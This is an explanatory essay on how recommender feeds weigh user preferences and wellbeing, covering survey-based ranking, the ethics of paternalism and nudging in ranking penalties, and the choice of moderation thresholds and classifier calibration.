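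Most users never rate most posts, so a model has to predict their answers from a small number of surveys. Meta does this for posts in Facebook's Feed and now also for short videos (Meta, *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*, 2026). Randomly chosen viewers answer the question "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Before the surveys, Meta's recommendations achieved only a 48.3% match with users' true interests, according to Social Media Today. Meta reports that engagement, retention and satisfaction have increased with the new model.

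Meta's survey question is about interests, though, so someone who can't stop watching celebrity gossip could truthfully give every clip the top rating. The same person might answer differently if asked, "Are you glad you watched this?" The survey may measure taste better than watch time does, but it doesn't measure whether people endorse spending their evening that way.

Other engineers have tried to predict whether people will return. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, designed a survey measure for individual posts that predicted next-day return better than engagement signals or other survey questions. The advantage was largest for users with little history. They trained a model on the answers and used it to adjust scores in the final ranking stage of a social media platform. In a 14-day experiment, engagement, retention and content quality improved.

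In the two-selves model, returning to an app is better evidence of welfare than a long visit, because the reflective self decides whether to open it. Evidence that social media use is a habit weakens this argument, since people may open an app without deciding to. A return the next day is also weak evidence of whether someone will be glad of the habit a year later.

The results from Meta and from Bakhshi and colleagues are encouraging because users and the business both appear to benefit. They don't show how a company would respond if a survey-based ranking made people happier but less active. In 2020, Facebook weakened its demotion of posts that users considered bad for the world after the stronger version reduced visits.

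With language models, recommender systems can ask users to state their goals in ordinary words. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe the feed they would like on Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover, and what would make a post useful or annoying. The rest received similar instructions and revised their descriptions alone. Software then used the descriptions to filter and rank real posts.

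Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to the one built from their first description, 29% preferred the original, and 23% had no preference. Those who worked alone split almost evenly. Popowski and colleagues think most people know roughly what they want but don't foresee the details, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a feed of light humour. The interview helped most when the first description left out something particular to the person.

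A skeptic could reply that the interview creates some of the preferences it records. Popowski and colleagues describe people's initial ideas about a feed as vague, unstable and fragmentary. If so, what someone ends up wanting depends partly on the language model's questions, and different questions might have led the same person to a different feed. A librarian who helps a reader narrow down a request has the same kind of influence, and few people object to that. This influence would matter more if a platform wrote the questions to steer people towards whatever was profitable.

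*Compass* (2026) instead prompts people to reflect while they scroll. Its users stated and refined their preferences more often than a comparison group did. But the prompts tended to make people reflect on whatever was on the screen, so the existing feed still influenced what they thought to ask for. The prompts were also too simple for finer requests, such as one participant's wish for an even mix of several interests. The study also suggests that people need to see their feed change before reflecting on it seems worth the effort.

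### When what people say is a poor guide

People may answer surveys with what they think they ought to want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. All of them said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, considers unreliable. The researchers then asked each participant to design a news feed for a fictional person, which should reduce the pressure to look good. The participants found these feeds more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and the feeds also drew on better sources.

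Designing for someone else introduces its own bias, because people sometimes choose healthier options for others than for themselves. Kim and colleagues also deliberately excluded four people whose behaviour matched what they said they wanted, so the study can't show how often behaviour and stated wants differ.

Their participants valued diversity when they designed a feed, whereas the Twitter users often rejected actual tweets from the other side. The studies involved different people and tasks, but both groups may have been sincere. Someone can believe in hearing opposing views and still dislike each one they see. "Stated preference" can therefore mean a general principle or judgments of particular posts, and designing for one will produce a different feed than designing for the other.

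People can misjudge their options even when they choose carefully. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), participants were willing to pay for a better algorithm, but each extra dollar they stood to gain from it raised the amount they would pay by only 15 cents on average.

Surveys also yield little data. Kleinberg and colleagues note that platforms have orders of magnitude more data on behaviour, and suggest using surveys mainly to find out where engagement is a trustworthy guide. Another option is to ask broader questions. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* takes all its weights from one questionnaire about each user's values, so nobody has to rate individual posts. More rigorous methods exist, such as repeatedly asking people to choose between two options, but Stray and colleagues point out that these demand a lot from participants.

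A different objection is that people can judge their own habits too harshly when they reflect on them. Stray and colleagues include entertainment in their list of values for recommenders, alongside knowledge and personal growth. A nurse who watches silly clips for an hour after a night shift might say in a survey that she wants more documentaries. If the platform acts on her answer, she may lose an hour of rest that did her good.

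The two-selves model leaves out this loss because it includes only the reflective self's welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat that self's preferences as the person's real ones. This choice strongly affects the result. With p at 0.75, the user in the example sees three unwanted items, each of which lowers welfare by 1. If each also gave the impulsive self pleasure worth 0.5, welfare would be 2.5 instead of 1. If the pleasure were worth 1.2, welfare would be 4.6, and the user would be better off with the gripping feed than with one that never hooked them. Data on clicks or session length can't determine how much that pleasure should count. Whether a platform may side with the reflective self when the user hasn't asked it to is a question about paternalism.

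### Why satisfying preferences is supposed to be good for people

Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that these difficulties undermine the usual justification for recommender systems. Researchers typically describe a recommender as software that estimates people's preferences and uses the estimates to suggest things that are good for them. This assumes that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off. Khosrowi and Beck object that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. They think the field relies on old economic ideas that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They therefore doubt that recommenders have real information about the preferences that matter.

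The justification can fail in more than one place. The party guest's choices don't match their preferences. The man who longs to be a poet has a sincere, considered preference, but satisfying it would make him miserable. Better surveys would help only with the first problem.

Khosrowi and Beck's criticism applies more strongly in some cases than in others. Kleinberg and colleagues define welfare, though they assume their definition rather than argue for it. A film site can also help people find films they enjoy without a theory of the good life. The criticism is most serious for platforms that use the penalised objective, V − λH, to decide how much harm to accept. If V is the chance of a click, these platforms need to explain why clicks should offset any harm to people.

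One way to answer Khosrowi and Beck is to rely only on consistent choices instead of assuming that every choice reveals a preference. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel propose treating x as better than y for someone if that person never chooses y when x is available. They prove that, under weak assumptions, these comparisons never form a cycle in which x is better than y, y better than z and z better than x. They also prove that any standard that ranks more options will sometimes overrule a person's choices.

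Bernheim and Rangel's standard works for someone who picks cooking videos over sport every time both are on offer. But suppose that at noon she sets the app to close at eleven that night, then at eleven switches the limit off and scrolls until one. She has chosen both to stop and to continue, so the standard doesn't rank either above the other. To rank them, someone would have to discount one of her choices, perhaps because she was tired at eleven, or because at noon she couldn't know what kind of day she would have. Khosrowi and Beck want economists, philosophers and computer scientists to work out when that is justified. Until they do, an engineer sides with her choice at eleven by training V on watch time, or with her choice at noon by training it on her stated goals.

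## Paternalism: when may a system protect users from their own choices?

An engineer who trains a recommender on what a user wanted at noon overrules what the same user picks at eleven that night. Doing this for the user's own good is paternalism. The best-known argument against it comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that only harm to others justifies coercing an adult. People may reason with, persuade or plead with someone for that person's own good, but they may not compel them. Mill applied this rule to the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties, so it covers more than governments.

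Later in *On Liberty*, Mill describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, he alone can judge whether crossing is worth the danger, so others should warn him and let him cross. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from thinking properly.

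Absorption alone does not justify interference, because the exception would then cover much of what people enjoy. Someone on their two-hundredth video at one in the morning may be absorbed, but so may someone reading the last chapter of a thriller, and nobody thinks that reader should be stopped.

Mill also discusses measures that discourage people without stopping them. He accepts warning labels on poison because any buyer would want to know what is in the bottle. He rejects a tax on alcohol whose only purpose is to make it harder to get, because such a tax differs from a ban only in degree. By the same reasoning, subtracting λH from a post's score for the viewer's own good partially removes the post and needs the same justification as removing it entirely.

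### Which actions are paternalistic

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit them. By this definition, a platform that acts on dieting videos purely for the good of viewers who haven't asked it to would be paternalistic if it interferes with their liberty or autonomy.

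| Action | Does it interfere with the viewer? | Is it paternalistic on Dworkin's conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the videos | Yes, nobody can watch them | Yes |
| Demoting them | Disputed, since viewers can still search for them | Disputed |
| Adding a warning label | No | No |
| Filtering them by default, with an off switch | Hardly, if viewers know about the switch | Probably not |

Demotion is the hardest intervention to classify. Dworkin considers it a clear case of interference to withhold information that a person has a right to have. Nobody has a right to be recommended a stranger's video, so demoting it doesn't deny viewers anything they were owed. A viewer who follows the video's maker has a better claim to see it. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that also covers interference with a person's decision-making, and secret demotion fits that definition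 more easily.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, drop the interference condition. In their example, Molly worries that her friend Ray has no smoke alarm. She expects him to refuse if she offers to buy one, so she buys it without asking and gives it to him. Ray is free to leave it in the box, but Molly has still acted paternalistically because she set out to get around his choice. On this view, even a filter that users can switch off is paternalistic if the platform turns it on regardless of what it thinks they want.

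Dworkin's condition about motives is also a problem. If a company removes dieting videos partly to please advertisers, the removal doesn't count as paternalism, because the company isn't acting only for viewers' good. But viewers have no more reason to accept the removal than if it were done only for their good, and arguably have less.

### Choices that are not voluntary

In *Legal Paternalism*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg compares a state that protects people from themselves to a parent who decides when a child must sleep. He thought the comparison held only in limited cases. In his view, the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is (quoted in Arneson, 1980, *Mill versus Paternalism*). Philosophers call this soft paternalism. Hard paternalism also allows interference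 with choices that people make freely and with full knowledge.

Soft paternalism justifies more intervention on a feed than in a shop, because people usually can't inspect a post before they see it. Someone who scrolls into footage of a killing did not choose to watch it. A platform that covers the video with a description and plays it for anyone who taps gives viewers a choice they would not otherwise have. A message after two hours asking whether someone wants to continue can serve as the temporary intervention, provided the platform accepts a considered "yes". Withholding a dieting video from an adult who has read the warning and still asks for it is hard paternalism.

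The difficulty is deciding when a choice is voluntary. People with self-control problems know what they are watching, and nobody forces them to continue. If giving in to temptation always counted as nonvoluntary, soft paternalism would permit almost everything that hard paternalism does. But it would offer no help to people who wish they could stop if giving in always counted as voluntary.

Dworkin draws another distinction that avoids part of this problem. A weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. For example, a weak paternalist might require a seat belt for someone who values safety above convenience but forgets to wear one. A strong paternalist also overrides ends that seem mistaken, such as a motorcyclist's preference for the wind in their hair over safety. In a recommender, it is weak paternalism to demote gripping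 videos after midnight for a user who has said they want to sleep, but strong paternalism to demote silly clips because the designers think documentaries are better for people. A single harm score can include both, so engineers who want to be only weak paternalists have to check whose goals H measures.

### When some default is unavoidable

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler argue that anyone who arranges options for other people can't avoid influencing what they choose. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and diners tend to take what they find there, so the manager might as well put the healthy food there and leave the cake within reach. Sunstein and Thaler call this a nudge, which is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing people's economic incentives. Nudges are supposed to help people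 reach goals they already have.

Mill made a similar argument about alcohol. He opposed taxing it just to discourage drinking, but he thought governments had to tax something to raise money and should start with the goods people can best spare, especially those that are harmful in excess. Feeds similarly have to choose what to show, because they can show only a handful of items, and the Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* points out that recommenders pick those items to keep people coming back.

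A platform has to show items in some order, but that doesn't justify any particular order. A company could use the same premise to defend an order that maximises advertising revenue. Sunstein and Thaler also need to show that the chosen order serves users' own goals and that users can easily reject it.

Users can't reject a platform's choices as easily on a feed as in a cafeteria. Diners who don't want the apple can see the cake on the shelf below, but someone scrolling may never learn of the posts that a ranking penalty pushed out of sight. Users can switch to a chronological feed in a few taps, but that means giving up the whole ranking to recover one kind of post. A platform could make rejection easier by showing each user the topics it demotes for them, with a switch to turn off each penalty.

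Dworkin distinguishes degrees of openness by whether people notice an arrangement meant to influence them, understand its purpose, or even know the psychological mechanism that makes it work. People can easily see a health warning on a cigarette packet and tell what it is for. At the other extreme, researchers hung a painting of eyes above an office coffee machine, and workers paid more for their coffee. Most of those questioned hadn't noticed the painting or hadn't connected it with payment. Secret demotion is closer to this case than to the health warning.

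Nudges may not need to be secret to work. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect. Dworkin also offers a test for hidden nudges that fits feeds well. A hidden nudge limits someone's autonomy if, on learning about it, they would reject its influence and it would stop affecting their choice. By this test, secretly demoting scams does little damage to autonomy because hardly anyone would object, while secretly demoting a user's favourite political commentator does much more.

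Platforms can't settle whether a nudge is manipulative just by asking people. Fox and Tannenbaum found in 2015 that Americans on the left generally supported nudges illustrated with a liberal cause and opposed them when the cause was conservative, while people on the right did the reverse. Users who complain about a demotion may therefore be objecting more to what was demoted than to the use of demotion.

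### Weighing those who err against everyone else

One rule for everybody is bound to hurt some people. Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, explains that economists responded with "asymmetric paternalism", which aims to help people who make mistakes a great deal while costing everyone else little. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, introduced the idea. In its simplest form, if a share e of users err, a platform should intervene when

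e × benefit to each user who errs > (1 − e) × cost to each of the rest.

Suppose 20% of users would regret watching a certain kind of video, and each of them gains 10 units of benefit from a filter that hides it. Each of the other users loses 1 unit because they miss something they would have enjoyed. The average gain per user is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the average loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the filter does more good than harm. If each of the others loses 3 units instead, the average loss rises to 2.4 and the filter does more harm than good. The gain and loss are equal when each of the others loses 2.5 units.

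An off switch reduces the filter's burden on users who don't need it. Suppose that burden is 3 for each of them who leaves the filter on, and 0.5 in time and effort for each who switches it off. If four-fifths of them switch it off, their average burden falls from 3 to 1, so the total burden is again 0.8. But the users who err can also switch it off, perhaps just when it was meant to help. If half of them do, the total benefit falls from 2 to 0.95, only slightly more than the total burden.

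The formula includes only the effects people feel from losing or avoiding videos. Resenting the platform's interference is also a harm, even for someone the filter helps. If that harm is 2 for every user, the original filter's benefit to those who err falls from 10 to 8, and its harm to the others rises from 1 to 3. The weighted benefit is then 1.6 and the weighted harm 2.4, so the filter fails the test. Whether to include this harm, and how large to make it, depends on how much autonomy matters in itself.

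### A sin tax inside the ranking

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, work out how strong an intervention should be when people differ in self-control. They use the example of a bag of potato chips, which has a price p, gives immediate pleasure v and causes later health harm c. A person ought to buy the bag when v > c + p. In the moment, though, an impulsive person gives the price and the harm only a fraction β of their proper weight, and buys when v > β(c + p).

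If β is 0.7 and the price and health cost add up to 10, that person buys any bag that brings more than 7 units of pleasure, although only those above 10 are worth it. A tax of

t = ((1 − β)/β)(c + p)

corrects the mistake. Here it comes to about 4.3, which raises the total cost to 14.3. The impulsive buyer counts 70% of that, or 10, and so buys only when it is worthwhile.

The penalty weight λ can do the same job in a feed. Videos are free, so the only cost is the later one, such as lost sleep. Suppose V measures a video's pull in the moment, v − βc, and H measures its later cost, c. The score is then

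V − λH = v − βc − λc.

With λ = 1 − β, this becomes v − c, which is what the video is really worth to the viewer. For a viewer with a β of 0.7, the right λ is 0.3. The tax has to be larger, about 0.43 per unit of c, because impulsive buyers also discount the tax, whereas software applies the whole penalty.

The right λ for an impulsive user is wrong for everyone else. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 20 have a β of 0.7 and 80 have perfect self-control. Each video causes 10 units of later harm, users' enjoyment of it is spread evenly from 0 to 20, and the system shows a video when its score is above zero. The table gives the total effect of different penalties, compared with no penalty.

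| λ | Gain to the 20 impulsive users | Loss to the other 80 | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.6 | 0.7 | +0.9 |
| 0.12 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 4.5 | 18.0 | −13.5 |

A small penalty λ blocks the videos that impulsive users would regret most, and takes from other users only videos that are barely worth their time. As λ rises, each further increase helps impulsive users less and harms the others more. The best single value here is 0.06, the share of impulsive users multiplied by 1 − β. A λ of 0.30 perfectly corrects the impulsive users' choices, but the other users lose four times as much in total as the impulsive users gain.

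O'Donoghue and Rabin reach the same conclusion about taxes. If everyone's welfare counts equally and some people are impulsive, the best tax in their model is always above zero. For example, when the health cost is twice the price and half of buyers have a β of 0.9, it is 14.9% of the price.

Still, a tax has advantages that a ranking penalty lacks. In their model the government returns the revenue to everyone equally, and since impulsive people buy more chips and so pay more of the tax, people with good self-control may end up better off. A ranking penalty raises no revenue to share. A shopper who wants the chips enough can also pay the tax and buy them, but a viewer can't pay extra to see a video that the penalty has kept out of the feed.

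O'Donoghue and Rabin also suggest "sin licences", under which a high tax would apply to everyone except those who had bought a cheap licence beforehand. People tend to judge their long-term interests well when deciding about next month, so those who would benefit from chips would buy the licence and the rest would not. A feed could similarly rank gripping videos lower at night unless the user had asked for them earlier in the day. This would reveal which users want protection without anyone estimating their β, but the lower ranking would also apply to people who never got round to choosing. It would also fail those who misjudge what they will want later, as hungry shoppers do.

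### Does the designer know better?

These calculations require the designer to know how many people err and how badly. Mill doubted that outsiders could know this. In another chapter of *On Liberty*, he argues that the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. Society, he says, has to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, and outsiders may misapply even the correct ones. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman have developed this into a broader objection to the new paternalism, which they say requires knowledge of people's true preferences and biases that policymakers don't have.

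Using the numbers above, suppose a platform sets λ at 0.06 because it believes 20% of users are impulsive, but the true figure is 8%. The penalty then gives impulsive users 0.6 and takes 0.8 from the others, so it does more harm than good.

O'Donoghue and Rabin answer that small interventions do little damage even when their designers are wrong. The loss here is only 0.2, compared with a gain of 0.9 if the platform had been right. They conjecture that even a 20 or 30% tax on potato chips would hardly hurt people who make no errors. They also think that, given how little policymakers know, the best policy will rarely be a ban. But they also worry that a policy aimed at one mistake can make another worse. For instance, a penalty on gripping videos would not help someone who watches too much because they are lonely, and it could deprive them of company.

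Platforms can also set a different λ for each user, which governments usually cannot do. This weakens Korobkin's point that one rule must harm many people, but it requires even more knowledge. Clicks don't show whether someone is watching for pleasure or on impulse, so a system may treat a person who loves football as if they couldn't stop watching it.

Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, accepts that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, so rejections are useful evidence. If most users switch off a filter and are still glad months later, the designer was probably wrong about them. Sunstein would consider bans only when the evidence of harm is very strong. Evidence that seat belts save lives meets that standard much more easily than evidence that a given video upset someone for an evening.

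However, ignorance about users is not a reason to set λ to zero. In the model, zero is right only if nobody is impulsive, which is also an assumption about users. The objection from ignorance therefore supports small penalties that users can reverse more than it supports ranking by engagement alone.

### The objection from respect

Some philosophers would object to paternalism even if designers knew everything. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) separates the practical argument that paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the argument that it violates a right to autonomy whatever its results. Dworkin traces the second argument to Kant. On Kantian views, denying adults the right to make their own decisions, even mistaken ones, treats them merely as a means to their own good.

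Two more recent philosophers explain why paternalism might be insulting as well as restrictive. Seana Shiffrin argues that a paternalist substitutes their own judgement for another person's on a matter that is rightfully that person's to decide. Jonathan Quong argues that paternalism is wrong because it is motivated by a low opinion of someone's abilities. Both descriptions fit a personalised λ closely. A system that estimates β for each user rates how badly that user runs their life, then acts on the rating without telling them. Making the penalty smaller doesn't help much, because a small correction can rest on the same low opinion as a large one.

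Consent is a better justification for protecting users from their own choices. Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, describes using a program to block all other software while finishing the chapter. Danaher adapts three tests of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz: whether people can reason about how to reach their goals, have an adequate range of options, and are free from coercion and manipulation. The blocking software removes options for a few hours, but it protects Danaher's plans from distraction, and Danaher concludes that it promotes autonomy. A penalty that users choose for themselves can also pass these tests, and it expresses no judgement by anyone else.

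Defenders of paternalism sometimes appeal to consent that people would give if asked. Dworkin mentions the argument that everyone who knows they might become depressed would agree in advance to a short intervention to prevent suicide. This is plausible because the danger is grave, the intervention is brief and the agreement is nearly universal. It is far harder to claim that everyone would agree to a recommender showing them fewer celebrity videos.

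Another reply is that engagement ranking doesn't respect users either. Rubel and colleagues describe how apps attract users with notifications, then keep them with rewards that are sometimes good and sometimes dull, much as slot machines do. They argue that this conditioning makes people's choices less authentic. If they are right, removing the conditioning from a feed restores people's judgement, and the objection from respect doesn't apply. The reply doesn't justify penalizing posts that people calmly and consistently want.

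### When the designer profits

Unlike a parent who sends a child to bed, a platform may gain or lose money from each decision it makes for a user's good. Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, cites substantial evidence that suppliers can manipulate beliefs, so companies can exploit the errors that paternalists want to correct. A company that knows which users are impulsive could use that knowledge to protect them or to sell their attention.

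Mill would not ban the sale of alcohol merely because dealers profit from drunkenness, since people also need dealers for legitimate use. But he called the dealers' interest in promoting excess "a real evil", and thought it justified restrictions on them that would otherwise infringe liberty. A designer's profit motive is thus a reason to regulate the designer, but it does not justify letting the designer regulate users.

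When a platform demotes links to rival sites and says it is protecting users, outsiders can't tell whether it acted for that reason or to benefit itself. They have more reason to believe a company that accepts a loss to protect users. But Facebook weakened a demotion after visits fell, which suggests there is a limit to the losses a company will accept.

Even a well-meaning platform has a kind of power that some philosophers object to. Rubel and colleagues explain the republican view of freedom, on which people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. Their example is a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He always gives it, but she still depends on his goodwill. Users of a feed depend on a company's goodwill in a similar way when it can change λ overnight without asking or telling them. Choosing a better λ doesn't solve this, but giving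 users a right to inspect or refuse it would help.

### Protecting people's beliefs

Feeds can also shield people from misleading material to keep their beliefs accurate. In April 2019, Facebook announced Click-Gap, which compares the traffic a website gets from Facebook with its traffic from the internet as a whole. Facebook demotes sites that get an unusually large share of their traffic from Facebook, because the operators of a site that is popular only there may have learned to exploit the ranking.

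Rubel and colleagues define epistemic paternalism as acting regardless of people's wishes because one judges that doing so might leave them better informed. They compare Facebook to a teacher, who doesn't let students' tastes determine the lesson. They count people as better informed only if their understanding of a question that interests them improves in some respect and worsens in none.

Rubel and colleagues argue that keeping dubious sites out of view supports users' autonomy. Most people want their beliefs to be accurate, so on reflection they wouldn't endorse a belief they picked up because such a site had gamed the ranking. Committed opponents of vaccination might not care about accuracy, but the researchers doubt that merely demoting a site would change these people's minds. Publishers can still post whatever they posted before, and the researchers think publishers have no strong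 claim to an audience for misinformation.

The defence works better for demoting false stories than for demoting sites by Click-Gap, which measures traffic rather than accuracy. A neighbourhood newsletter that finds nearly all its readers through Facebook could have a large gap and still be accurate. Demoting it would leave its readers worse informed, which is the opposite of what the paternalist intends.

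Rubel and colleagues also rely on harm to others. They cite the return of measles to the United States and argue that people who fall ill because of vaccine hesitancy have a strong claim against a platform that does nothing. But if false posts make other people ill, Mill's harm principle already allows society to act against those posts, without any appeal to paternalism. A better test of paternalism is a false belief that hurts nobody else, such as the belief that the moon landings were staged. The case for overriding users then has to rest entirely on the value of accurate beliefs to people who may not have asked for help.

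Click-Gap may also leave users less free than its defenders suppose. They write that it doesn't dominate anyone, but also that Facebook won't switch it off for users who object. That refusal should count against it on the republican view of freedom they endorse.

Demotion has little effect on echo chambers, groups whose members don't hear from outside sources and learn to distrust them. Rubel and colleagues discuss r/incels, a Reddit forum for people who struggle to find partners, where moderators banned dissenters. Reddit closed it in 2017 for encouraging violence, a reason based on harm to others. Reddit could have taken a gentler step earlier by adding a link to an opposing view, or to a place where members could discuss their ideas with people who disagreed. Rubel and colleagues would still call this paternalistic if Reddit did it for members' benefit without being asked. Mill would consider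 it ordinary persuasion, since it adds something to read without removing anything.

### Children and teenagers

Mill excluded children from his principle because he thought that people who still need others to care for them must be protected from their own actions as well as from outside injury. Dworkin puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind, but on whoever objects to interfering with a child.

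Each of the earlier arguments changes when the users are children. If 60% of twelve-year-olds would come to regret watching a type of video, and a filter would benefit each of them by 10 and harm each of the others by 3, the average benefit per child would be 6 and the average harm 1.2. The same filter did more harm than good for adults, when only 20% erred. Judging that a twelve-year-old is worse at weighing later harms is also not insulting, because it is usually true. And a child's agreement to a platform's terms is weak evidence of consent.

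These reasons weaken gradually as children grow up, though the law has to pick an age. The Cosmos Institute describes autonomy as a capacity that people develop by making judgements and learning from the results. A seventeen-year-old whose feed has never required any judgement will be poorly prepared for one that does. Rubel and colleagues imagine someone raised in a closed religious community that restricts information. As an adult, this person faces no outside barrier to leaving, but has such a narrow idea of what is possible that their freedom is incomplete. A feed that kept teenagers from every unfamiliar way of life could have a similar, smaller effect. These arguments favour protecting teenagers from specific dangers, such as videos that encourage starvation, while leaving them free to explore ideas and loosening the limits as they get older.

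Protecting children can also restrict adults. Mill objected to limiting the number of beer shops to reduce temptation, because it inconvenienced everyone just because some would drink too much, and it treated working people as children. A platform that can't tell its users' ages and gives everyone the teenage feed does the same to adults. Checking ages avoids this, but then adults have to prove who they are to see content they are already entitled to.

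## Setting the threshold for removing a post

A platform has to decide how sure it must be that a post breaks a rule before removing the post, no matter whom the rule protects. A ranking penalty can be any size, but removal is all or nothing, so the software needs a cut-off. In decision theory, the cut-off depends on the harm of removing a post that breaks no rule (C_fp, for false positive) and the harm of leaving up a post that does (C_fn, for false negative).

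Suppose a post has a probability p of breaking the rules. Removing it is a mistake only if it is innocent, so removal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp. Leaving it up is a mistake only if it is a violation, so that has an expected cost of p × C_fn. The two are equal when p is

t = C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn),

and removal costs less whenever p is above t.

If a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold t is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The platform should then remove a post with a 25% chance of breaking the rules, even though it probably follows them. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed violation, t is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and a post with an 85% chance of breaking the rules stays up.

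The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either. We can also calculate that ratio from a given threshold. If removing a post and leaving it up are the only options, a threshold of 0.98 makes sense only for someone who thinks a wrongful removal is 49 times as bad as a miss.

### The probability has to be right

The rule needs a true probability, but classifiers produce scores that may be too high or too low. If a classifier is calibrated, 90% of the posts it scores at 0.9 are violations.

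Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested the calibration of a commercial toxicity model on 142,658 online comments from a public dataset that records the fraction of human raters who called each comment toxic. When the model gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, an average of 49% of raters called it toxic. A platform with a removal threshold of 0.9 would remove such comments. If the raters' 49% is the true probability, and a miss counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful removal as 9, then removing the comment has an expected harm of 4.6, compared with 0.5 for leaving it up.

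Engineers can correct scores like these after training. Yadav used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the frequency observed near it while keeping the comments in the same order. On a random sample of comments, this cut the average gap between the model's probabilities and the raters' from 0.33 to 0.13. Engineers can also use temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant to make it more or less confident. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, found that temperature scaling makes thresholds interpretable but doesn't change which kinds of error a model tends to make.

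More expensive models are not always better calibrated. Yadav compared the cheap model with 14 frontier models, from families including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini 3, on 56 of the comments. GPT-5.6-sol was the best calibrated, with an average gap of 0.05. The cheap model's gap was 0.155, slightly smaller than those of Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The cheap model also ranked a randomly chosen toxic comment above a harmless one 83% of the time, compared with 84% to 91% for the frontier models, which cost ten to a thousand times as much. Only GPT-5.6-sol was significantly better, but the sample of 56 comments was too small to detect most differences, and Yadav doesn't claim that the models are equally accurate. On the full set, the cheap model scored 79%, while a simple statistical model trained on the same comments scored 91%.

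Calibration can also fail when violations become more or less common. A score that correctly indicates a probable violation during a riot can go mostly to innocent posts a month later. For example, if a filter flags 90% of violations and 1% of innocent posts, 91% of flagged posts are violations when one post in ten breaks the rules. When only one in a thousand does, that share falls to 8%, because the innocent posts flagged by mistake far outnumber the violations caught.

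The best model also depends on how common violations are. Suppose model A wrongly flags 2% of innocent posts and misses 30% of violations, while model B wrongly flags 8% and misses 10%. If a wrongful flag counts as 1 and a miss as 10, the average weighted error per post is 0.62 with A and 0.26 with B when 20% of posts are violations. When only 1% are violations, it is 0.05 with A and 0.09 with B. *Safety-Flag* reports the same pattern among real models. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest weighted error in most conditions, but OLMo-2-7B was better when at most 5% of content was harmful, and Gemma-2-9B was better only when harmful content was common and misses were weighted heavily.

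### Severity and human review

A platform needs a different threshold for each kind of violation because missing some violations does far more harm than missing others. If the harm of a wrongful removal is set at 1, the harm of missing a piece of spam might be 0.25 and that of missing a death threat 50. The thresholds are then 0.8 for spam and about 0.02 for death threats.

The second figure should give a designer pause, because 49 out of every 50 posts with a 2% chance of being a real threat are something else, such as a joke or a song lyric. Few people would want software to delete them all. A better option is to pay someone to look. If review costs C_h and reviewers always decide correctly, review is the cheapest option when C_h is less than both p × C_fn and (1 − p) × C_fp. The single threshold then becomes two:

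- leave the post up if p is below C_h / C_fn,
- remove it if p is above 1 − C_h / C_fp,
- send anything in between to a reviewer.

The table shows the results when a wrongful removal costs 1 and a review costs 0.5.

| Type of violation | Cost of a miss | Threshold without review | Range sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.25 | 0.80 | none |
| Abuse | 5 | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Death threat | 50 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.50 |

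No spam goes to review, because a missed piece of spam does too little harm to justify a reviewer's time. For abuse and threats, the harm from a missed post affects only the lower threshold. The upper threshold, for automatic removal, depends on how much worse a wrongful removal is than a review. A company that removes posts automatically only above 0.98 may therefore care a great deal about harm, if it sends the doubtful posts below 0.98 to reviewers. If it leaves them up instead, the same threshold implies that it cares much less.

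The harm from a wrongful removal also varies. X checks posts from followed accounts less strictly, which implies that a wrongful removal does more harm when the viewer follows the author. A violation seen by ten times as many people may do ten times the harm, but wrongly removing a post with that audience also deprives ten times as many people of it. A larger audience therefore justifies a lower threshold only if part of the harm from a wrongful removal stays fixed, such as a mark against the author's account.

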